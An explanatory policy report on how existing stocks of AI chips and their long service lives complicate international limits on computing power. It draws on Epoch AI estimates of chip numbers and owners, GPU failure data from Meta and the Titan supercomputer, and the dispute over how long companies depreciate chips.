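# Existing AI Chip Stocks and Hardware Lifespans as a Problem for Limits on Computing Power

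## What compute limits count, and why a starting inventory matters

Limits on computing power, or compute, are proposals for slowing or controlling the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Developers build the most capable AI systems by running enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised processors. Several groups of researchers want governments to agree to restrict that arithmetic, the processors, or the output of the factories that make them. Compute appeals to these researchers because it requires physical hardware, which is harder to obtain than a copy of an algorithm. A leading processor costs tens of thousands of dollars, and frontier work takes thousands of them. But millions of these processors already exist, they keep working for years, and nobody has a verified count of who holds them.

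An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips. In training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well on a body of data. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chip can usually do both, so a count of chips does not show how their owners use them.

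### The units

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. It estimates that the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was about four times that size.

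Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the same figure for the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format that is adequate for much AI work.) A chip with twice the H100's peak therefore counts as two. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so two clusters with the same figure may differ in what they can train.

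Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Training runs fall well short of that peak, and Scher and colleagues assume half of it in their cost estimates. At that rate, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousand would take about 12 days.

### Three things a limit can restrict

A compute limit can apply to the size of a training run, the chips a party holds, or the chips manufacturers make each year. Proposals often combine these limits, and people call any of them a compute cap, so they are easy to confuse.

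A limit on training runs caps the total FLOP a run may use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found four that specify such a cap: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). Their caps differ by up to a factor of 1,000.

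| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring above | Limit on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none listed | none listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

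A ceiling on training runs restricts how people use chips without removing any, but enforcing it still requires knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues argue that, with current technology, inspectors cannot rule out misuse of chips they have not located. Remote checks through the chip's own software do not solve this problem, because an owner could avoid them by declining to install the software update.

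A limit on holdings restricts the hardware itself, either at one site or across a whole country. The hardware limits in the table come close to limits on holdings, since a cluster's speed depends on how many chips it contains. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. A frontier data centre has thousands of chips, but 16 H100s running at half their peak would still reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training begins in the draft, in about a week, and the 10²⁴ ceiling in about two years.

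A production cap limits how many new AI chips, or how much new capacity, manufacturers may produce in a year. Only two of the eight proposals in the comparison include one, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and Scher and colleagues. It is probably the easiest of these limits to police, because so few companies can make the parts that inspectors would have only a handful of plants to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

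### Stock and flow

Chip production is a flow, measured per year, while the chips in existence are a stock, measured on a given date. Suppose a city's residents own 100,000 cars, buy 10,000 new ones a year and scrap 6,000, and the council then limits new sales to 5,000 a year. A year later the city still has 99,000 cars. If the council wanted no more than 80,000, it would have to cap the total number of cars, which would require a register of them. If the cars had no number plates and many were kept in locked garages, the council could not tell whether residents were complying with the cap.

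A production cap does not shrink the installed stock (all AI chips that exist and can still work, whether running or in storage) on the day it takes effect. How fast the stock shrinks after that depends on service life, the time from a chip's installation until it fails for good or its owner withdraws it. A cap on the stock itself could take effect at once, but the parties would first need a baseline, an agreed and checked inventory of existing chips from which to measure the limit, and they don't have one. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of about 20 million frontier AI chips, which Epoch AI, an outside research group, compiled largely from public information.

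If production keeps growing quickly, new chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, and a system that tracked all of them would cover most of what exists. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk still comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. A group with enough hidden chips for a forbidden training run can carry it out no matter how many monitored chips exist elsewhere. That seems right for an agreement meant to prevent any such run, but the argument is weaker if the worry is the balance of power between states, where shares do matter. A production cap would also slow the growth in new chips' share, so tracking only new chips would cover less of the total.

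The leftover stock may also become more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that improvements in algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. If that continued for three years, 1,000 hidden chips could then do work that takes 27,000 today. This is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research on AI algorithms. If that restriction worked, the gain would be smaller, but how much smaller is unknown.

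Declared chips also create a risk of breakout, a party's rapid move to forbidden activity before others can respond. A government that had declared every chip it owned could still expel the inspectors and begin a large training run. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and write that a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild if countries decommissioned their existing chips and the supply chain behind them. They chose to let the chips stay so that people could keep using today's AI models, and they rely on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. Under that plan, other governments also need the baseline to judge how quickly a defector might move, because that depends on what hardware it has.

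Nuclear arms control has the same division between stock and flow. A production cutoff is an agreement to stop making fissile material for weapons, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a weapon's chain reaction. It leaves existing stocks in place unless it says otherwise. Unaccounted-for stocks of this material changed the aims of the disarmament talks of the 1950s.

### Three tasks for enforcement

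Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three tasks, building on a grouping in the draft by Scher and colleagues:

- **Stop misuse of monitored chips.** This succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- **Track new chips.** This succeeds if every new chip that could contribute to a violation goes into a monitored facility.
- **Find existing chips.** This succeeds if no facility large enough for a violation remains unknown.

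Most existing chips would come under monitoring through the declarations each party makes on joining the agreement. What follows is mainly about finding undeclared chips, meaning working chips that a party has left out of its declaration, by mistake or on purpose. If tracking kept every new chip out of hidden sites, inspectors would need to find the old ones only once, at the start. They would have to keep searching indefinitely if some new chips still reached hidden sites.

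Koopmanschap and Barten consider misuse and tracking technically manageable because each has a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a facility is doing, they can have its power cut, and if tracking fails, governments can halt chip production. There is no such fallback for chips that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as better algorithms and hardware make violations possible in smaller facilities. Their argument covers only engineering. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles and the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so even the two easier tasks may be harder than the argument suggests.

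The proposals differ in how much attention they give to finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten classify Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal as including a production cap and production tracking, but no registry of chip locations and no measure specifically for detecting hidden facilities. The proposal does provide for challenge inspections, which are on-demand visits to suspected sites, and these could turn up some hidden chips. Scher and colleagues include a registry and many detection methods. They also reject a purely voluntary declaration, arguing that each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

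Government talks are nowhere near this level of detail. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for AI incidents, but neither measure comes with enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving their content or a timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). US officials also described an understanding that humans must take part in decisions on major military operations, but neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington still restricts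 sales of its most advanced chips to China, but those restrictions, too, only slow the flow of new chips and don't affect the ones already there.

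## How many AI chips exist and who owns them

Chip makers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell. The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, which uses company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The group's sales database showed a little over 15 million when it was first released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Most of the difference probably comes from three more months of sales, since Epoch AI estimates that the total was about 16 million at the end of September 2025.

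Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the rate was about sixfold a year. The cumulative computing power of all chips sold tripled in 2025, growing a little faster than quarterly sales because it started from a small base. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

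At these rates, the 20 million figure is already out of date. Sales in 2025 alone made up about 13 million of it. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times as large, the total would pass 50 million by the end of the year, and negotiators who set a limit using a year-old count would miss more than half of the existing capacity. That total is an extrapolation, but recent shipments suggest that growth has continued. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

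### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Nvidia's chips provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so the Nvidia estimate matters most. Epoch AI builds it in five steps:

1. Start with the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter from computing products, and remove the 1–5% that probably comes from software and cloud services.
2. Divide the rest among chip models, mainly using what Nvidia has told investors. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of sales from Blackwell, then its newest generation, in the quarter that ended in January 2025.
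3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get a number of chips. For the H100 and its successor the H200, Epoch AI assumes $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024.
4. Multiply the number of chips by the model's speed relative to an H100. Google's TPUv7, for instance, counts as about 2.3.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, then report the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

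The number of chips sold can be estimated by dividing revenue by average price. One example is the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia had $102.3 billion of computing revenue, of which about $99 billion was probably hardware. The H20 brought in roughly 13% of that hardware revenue, or $12.9 billion. At an average price of $12,200, that makes about 1.06 million chips. Reuters separately reported that analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million. Because the H20 is much slower than the H100, those chips add far fewer than a million H100-equivalents to the total.

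Sales figures from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provide another check on Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million Blackwell chips, both figures excluding China. Huang was counting dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so his figure corresponds to 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, which is a good match for an outside estimate. The Blackwell figure is about 15% too low, perhaps because the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper or assumes too high a price for Blackwell. A treaty would have to define a chip, since otherwise one party could correctly declare 6 million chips where an inspector would correctly count 3 million.

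The evidence is thinner for the other designers. For Google, Epoch AI estimates what the company pays Broadcom and divides it by an estimated price per TPU, based on component costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on the company's disclosure of how many Trainium2 chips it has, along with evidence from large data centres. Epoch AI has the least confidence in this estimate (*AI Chip Sales*). For Huawei, it combines analysts' figures, which can differ widely. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. The documentation uses a figure close to SemiAnalysis's.

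In most of the published ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. The ranges are narrowest for companies whose investors expect detailed accounts, and a government hiding chips would not publish such accounts. The method can therefore give treaty negotiators a rough world total, but it can't confirm how many chips a particular party holds.

### Sold chips and working chips

The 20 million figure is a running total of sales, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or been retired. It expects this to make little difference because most of the capacity is new. Based on its growth figures, sales in 2024 and 2025 made up roughly nine-tenths of the total at the end of 2025.

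A larger gap comes from the delay between sale and use. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The final buyer then has to install the hardware. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. According to Epoch AI, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the usual delay from sale to operation is three months, or about 12 million if it is six months.

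The 20 million sales figure is more useful for a treaty than either of these, because it also counts chips that have been sold but not yet installed, which their owners could put into servers within weeks. But Epoch AI's total excludes unsold stock held by Nvidia and other makers, chips from smaller manufacturers, and the gaming chips that some AI developers use. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers.

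### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of those to TPUs, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

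The table combines these estimates with Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown of Epoch AI's data. The rows for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle and for other named companies come from subtracting published figures, so they are rougher than the rest.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | about 7 million | about 35% |
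| Other named companies, including xAI | about 1.4 million | about 7% |
| China | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| Other | 3.4 million | 17% |

The China row covers chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels, including Huawei's. It leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. It also doesn't show how much the Chinese government controls.

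The "Other" row includes smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories. It also includes many projects backed by governments outside the United States to build national AI capacity. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, although companies appear to own most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten write that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which makes hidden facilities possible. This is a fair description of the public data, but most of these owners are probably ordinary businesses that Epoch AI has had no reason to list, and Nvidia or its distributors may know who they are.

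"Other" is also a remainder. Epoch AI calculates it by subtracting the chips of named owners from the total, so a mistake about a named owner can affect this row too. Epoch AI (2026) corrected one such error on 15 April 2026, nine days after announcing the ownership database. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, so they were counted under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

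A 5% error is small for research on industry trends, but here it amounts to 1 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole China row. That would be enough for 62,500 sites at the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors who relied on the first version of the data could have searched for a million H100-equivalents that didn't exist. An undercount of the same size would have hidden that amount from them. Epoch AI could find and fix the mistake because it controlled all the data, but treaty parties would each hold only part of it.

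### Owners, hosts and users

A chip's owner and user may be different companies, and the chip may be in a third country. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI company formerly called xAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. When Anthropic agreed to rent the site in 2026, the use of about 300,000 H100-equivalents of computing power passed from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without any chips moving.

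OpenAI owns very little hardware but had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, less than a third of what Google owned. Together with Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta's AI laboratory, they used about 6 million, which is under 40% of the capacity running at the time, assuming chips began operating three months after sale. A treaty that covered only the best-known AI developers would therefore miss most of the chips.

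A chip's owner, host government and user can each do different things under a treaty. Owners have the purchase records, so they are best placed to declare the chips. The host government can admit inspectors to a site or cut its power. The user decides what the chips compute, so they would be the one to break a limit on training runs. A register of owners would need updating when someone sold chips, while a register of users could change whenever a rental contract began or ended.

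Epoch AI has also used customs records and production data to estimate which countries the chips are in. According to its listing of AI chip research, 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The US figure is close to the 71% owned by the five large US companies only by coincidence, since those companies keep some of their chips abroad and other owners have chips in the United States. The Chinese figure is about twice China's share in the ownership table, which may be partly because the table omits smuggled chips.

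Inspectors can't use country totals to work out which buildings to visit. Epoch AI keeps a separate survey of large data centres and uses permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm details of each site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this survey covers facilities with 15% of the world total, or about 3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so the remaining 85% includes chips in many data centres that nobody has tried to hide.

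Koopmanschap and Barten put the total at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips" and attribute 1.12 million of them to China, but these figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. China's figure can't be a count of physical chips, because Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025, according to estimates by You and colleagues, and Nvidia sold China roughly another million H20s in 2024. As a share of the total, China's figure matches Epoch AI's estimate that the country owned just over 5% of the world's computing power. The 15% is also a share of computing capacity.

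The number of physical chips is easy to confuse with the number of H100-equivalents because the two totals are about the same. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. Nvidia made about half of those chips but provided about two-thirds of the capacity, so its chips averaged about 1.3 H100-equivalents each, while the others averaged about 0.7. The two totals will diverge as newer chips make up more of the stock. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

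### Problems with the H100-equivalent as a treaty unit

Two parties could agree on how many chips of each model exist and still disagree about the total in H100-equivalents, because versions of the same model can have different ratings. The published ratings that You and colleagues collected for versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B run from 560 to 800 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 2,000 trillion for the H100. A million 910Bs could therefore count as anything from 280,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Under the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep 57 of them outside a monitored facility at the lower rating, but only 40 at the higher one. The newer 910C had no published 8-bit rating, so You and colleagues assumed that it was twice the 16-bit rating.

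Memory is a second source of disagreement. A chip running a large model must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory, and the speed of that transfer, called bandwidth, often limits the chip more than its arithmetic speed does. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. Amazon's Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 but only two-thirds of its rated arithmetic speed. A party with 1.5 million Trainium2 chips would therefore have the same number of H100-equivalents as one with a million H100s, but about 50% more memory.

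Chip counts also leave out interconnect, the links between chips. Large training runs split the work among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. A thousand H100s in separate offices count the same as a thousand in one well-connected cluster, though only the cluster would be much use for training a large model. Epoch AI's sales estimates mostly exclude Nvidia's revenue from networking equipment, so they can't show how much of the stock is connected well enough for large training runs.

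Numerical precision matters less, at least for now. Epoch AI points out that halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, so most chips rank roughly the same at 8 bits as at 16. The exceptions are chips that lack one of the formats. For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rating. Some developers now use 4-bit numbers, and an 8-bit rating doesn't reflect the extra speed of chips that can run faster at 4 bits.

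In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as the arithmetic that H100-equivalents measure. Epoch AI then found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. On those figures, each H100-equivalent supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Even if a cap on H100-equivalents held exactly, the total work that chips can do could still rise a lot.

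Such a cap would also encourage designers to improve whatever it didn't count. Nvidia has already designed chips to fit limits of this kind. It made the A800, H800 and H20 for China to comply with the US export rules of the time. Under a treaty, a designer could keep a chip's 8-bit speed low and give it more memory and faster links.

The parties could avoid some of these disputes by declaring physical chips by model and agreeing in advance on a conversion rate for each model. They would still have to decide how much weight to give memory and links. The United States and China would each have a stake in that decision, because they hold different mixes of chips and any set of weights would make one side's stock look larger.

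## How long AI chips stay in use

Published estimates of how long an AI chip lasts range from one year to ten, partly because they measure different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks beyond repair. Its economic life ends when it earns less than its electricity and upkeep cost, or when a newer chip could earn more from the same power supply. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads the purchase price in its accounts.

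A chip leaves the installed stock only when it physically fails or someone deliberately destroys it. It can still train models elsewhere after it becomes unprofitable to run in a large data centre, and it may still run at full speed after it has been fully depreciated. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for working chips that owners have withdrawn from service.

### How often chips fail

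The most widely quoted failure figures come from Meta, which trained its language model Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. The GPUs advanced in step, so a fault in one could force the whole job to restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those faults had cost Meta a chip, the yearly loss would be:

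1. Add the two kinds of fault: 148 + 72 = 220.
2. Divide by the number of GPUs: 220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days.
3. Scale up to a year: 1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = about 9%.

*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov's article for the technology outlet Tom's Hardware, multiplies this 9% figure by three to get a loss of 27% over three years. At a constant rate, the loss would be about 25%, because chips that have already failed cannot fail again. Even at that rate, 57% of the chips would still work after six years.

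Permanent losses are probably well below 9% a year, because many faults leave the chip usable. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how A100 and H100 GPUs handle memory errors. Error-correcting circuits fix a single wrong bit automatically. If two bits are wrong, the GPU replaces that row of memory with a spare. If it has no spares, it can stop the affected program and mark the bad address as unusable. Staff may have to reset the GPU or reboot the server, but they can then keep using the chip.

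Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors over 855 days on the 848 A100-generation GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. That is about 75 errors per GPU, so most of these errors did not mean a lost chip. A single GPU produced 99% of the errors in the largest category. Double-bit memory errors, which might lead staff to replace a GPU, affected only six GPUs, mostly during the machine's testing phase. However, Delta's GPUs were used less heavily than most commercial ones, since its A100s were busy only about half the time.

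Meta's own record is less clear about repairs. Its staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions. But the software may have done so by moving the job to a spare machine without fixing the broken one.

Newer figures from Meta are lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in GPU computation and GPU memory caused 30% of them. If each server had eight GPUs, the Llama 3 method gives a fault rate of about 3% a year. Including every fault in devices on the servers' internal data connections raises the rate to 5%, but only some of those devices were GPUs.

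A few bad machines can inflate a count of faults. In the same job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. They also credit part of the improvement in GPU faults to isolating misbehaving GPUs quickly. Some of those GPUs may have needed replacement, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean that fewer chips broke.

Engineers at Meta found a similar pattern in the company's research clusters and called the machines that kept failing "lemon nodes". *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) attributes these failures to wrong settings, ageing or hardware defects. An owner can correct wrong settings without replacing anything, and can often repair a defective server by replacing a part other than the GPU.

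IBM reported higher hardware failure rates, of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures. Even 2% a month adds up to more than a fifth of the hardware in a year. But hardware failures include more than dead GPUs, and many of IBM's cases went to the vendor for repair. A party with undeclared chips would find repairs harder to get, because sending the chips back to the manufacturer could reveal their existence.

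### The Titan supercomputer

The Delta study covers less than two and a half years, and the Meta figures cover much shorter periods. A longer record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which ran 18,688 Nvidia GPUs at a time from 2012 to 2019. Titan was a scientific machine and its GPUs are much older than today's AI chips, but researchers have published each GPU's history.

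Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analysed 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had recorded failures, many after about three and a half years. The other 15,099 had no recorded failure, though some may have been removed from the machine before they had time to fail. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, so Oak Ridge must have added over 10,000 newer ones, more than twice the number that had failed.

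Dividing failures by total running time partly corrects for this. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), the study that published the records, covers more than 100,000 GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU running for one year), so 4,220 failures come to about 4% a year. The few failures among the newer GPUs would hardly change this figure. But it is an average, and the failure rate changed greatly over time because the problem that caused most of the failures appeared only in 2016.

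*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the same Titan data but assumes that 30% of chips fail each year, based on Titan's GPUs lasting an average of 2.8 years before failure. That average probably leaves out the GPUs that never failed, which would make it too low. At a rate of 30% a year, Titan would have had about 30,000 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, roughly seven times as many as it had.

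Most of Titan's GPU failures came from corrosion of a resistor on the circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, a summary of the 2020 study. GPUs farther from the cool air failed more often, as did those that the job scheduler used more heavily. In the blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looks at the survival curves for the best-cooled third of the machine, where more than 95% of GPUs survived for three years. After six years, over 90% had survived in the coolest positions within that third, and over 60% in the warmest.

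Any single failure rate is a risky basis for a treaty, because chips from the same production run can share a defect that appears only after several years, as Titan's did. Goedecke points out that newer Nvidia chips draw more power and might be less reliable. Still, the Titan record and Meta's newer figures both suggest losses of a few percent a year. At that rate, most chips would outlast the six years that many companies assume in their accounts.

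### How long owners keep chips running

A much shorter estimate has circulated since 2024. Shilov reported that an unnamed person, described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected a data-centre GPU to last one to two years, or three at most. The estimate assumed that the GPU was busy 60–70% of the time. Tom's Hardware could not verify who the person was.

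Goedecke traced the claim to a screenshot that Tech Fund, an anonymous investor, posted online. The screenshot looked like others that Tech Fund had credited to Tegus, which pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour for interviews. Goedecke argues that such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it. The speaker offered the three-year limit as an opinion. The "year or two" in the quotation seems to describe constant heavy use, so the shorter estimate may come from a misreading.

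Statements from the companies suggest that chips stay in use for longer than three years. According to Goedecke, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at 100% utilisation. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that it had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia began making the A100 in 2020, so AWS should already have retired many of them if chips lasted only three years. Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew some older GPU models about seven to nine years after Nvidia released them.

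These statements are good evidence against a three-year maximum, but they don't give an average. Google's statement doesn't include how many TPUs of the same age have failed. Goedecke raises the possibility that AWS kept its servers going by replacing the GPUs inside them, perhaps from a backlog of unused A100s. Both companies also benefit if investors believe that chips last a long time. Azure's withdrawals show when Microsoft stopped renting out a chip model, which could be well before the chips stopped working.

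Public research centres have less reason to buy each new generation of chips. At Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, GPUs do intensive work for five to six years and are busy 85–94% of that time. They then do lighter work for several more years, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). The study spreads the emissions from making the GPUs over ten years, six of intensive use and four of lighter use. Such long intensive use is hard to reconcile with a three-year limit.

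Owners usually retire chips because something better is available. Goedecke cites a claim that the B100, a newer Nvidia chip, uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. If so, it does two and a half times as much work per unit of electricity. An owner who can't get more power would do well to replace working A100s, while one with spare power could run both. Oak Ridge made this kind of choice when it shut down Titan, which could have kept running, and put its money into a faster successor, Summit.

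Google's Jeff Dean, in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), wrote that a new accelerator design typically needs to stay in use for at least three years to be economically viable. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year as newer hardware improves, and it ignores failures because their effect seemed small in comparison. At that rate, a six-year-old chip would be worth about 14% of its purchase price, but its rated speed, and so its count in H100-equivalents, would not have changed.

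### The dispute over write-off periods

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, a practice called depreciation, rather than recording it all as an expense in the year they buy it. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 a year to costs over six years, or $10,000 a year over three. The longer period makes profits look higher in the first three years.

SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes how cloud companies lengthened these periods. Amazon extended the period for its servers from three years to four in 2020 after finding that it could use them for longer. By 2024, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all reached six years. They made these changes before most of their spending on AI, so the six-year assumption comes largely from experience with ordinary servers. The table combines SiliconANGLE's figures with Meta's period and Amazon's 2025 change.

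| Company | Write-off period for servers |
|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 6 years |
| Microsoft | 6 years |
| Amazon | 6 years, cut to 5 for some servers in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years since 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years |
| Lambda | 5 years |
| Nebius | 4 years |

CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which mainly rent out AI chips, depreciate similar hardware over periods ranging from four to six years. These periods are therefore only a rough guide to how long such chips stay useful.

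Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the US housing collapse of 2008, argues that the large technology companies' periods are too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and called the practice "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports a reply by analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro. They argued that:

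- better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch;
- answering users' queries often doesn't require the latest chips, so a larger number of old ones can do the job;
- Chinese buyers want any AI chips they can get, including through the black market.

SiliconANGLE also defends fairly long lifespans. It expects a chip to spend its first two years on training, the next two answering users' queries, and years five and six on work that can wait, such as analysing data in bulk. But it thinks faster product cycles will push the large cloud companies towards five years. These are forecasts, and SiliconANGLE discloses that many of the companies it covers are sponsors or clients of businesses linked to it.

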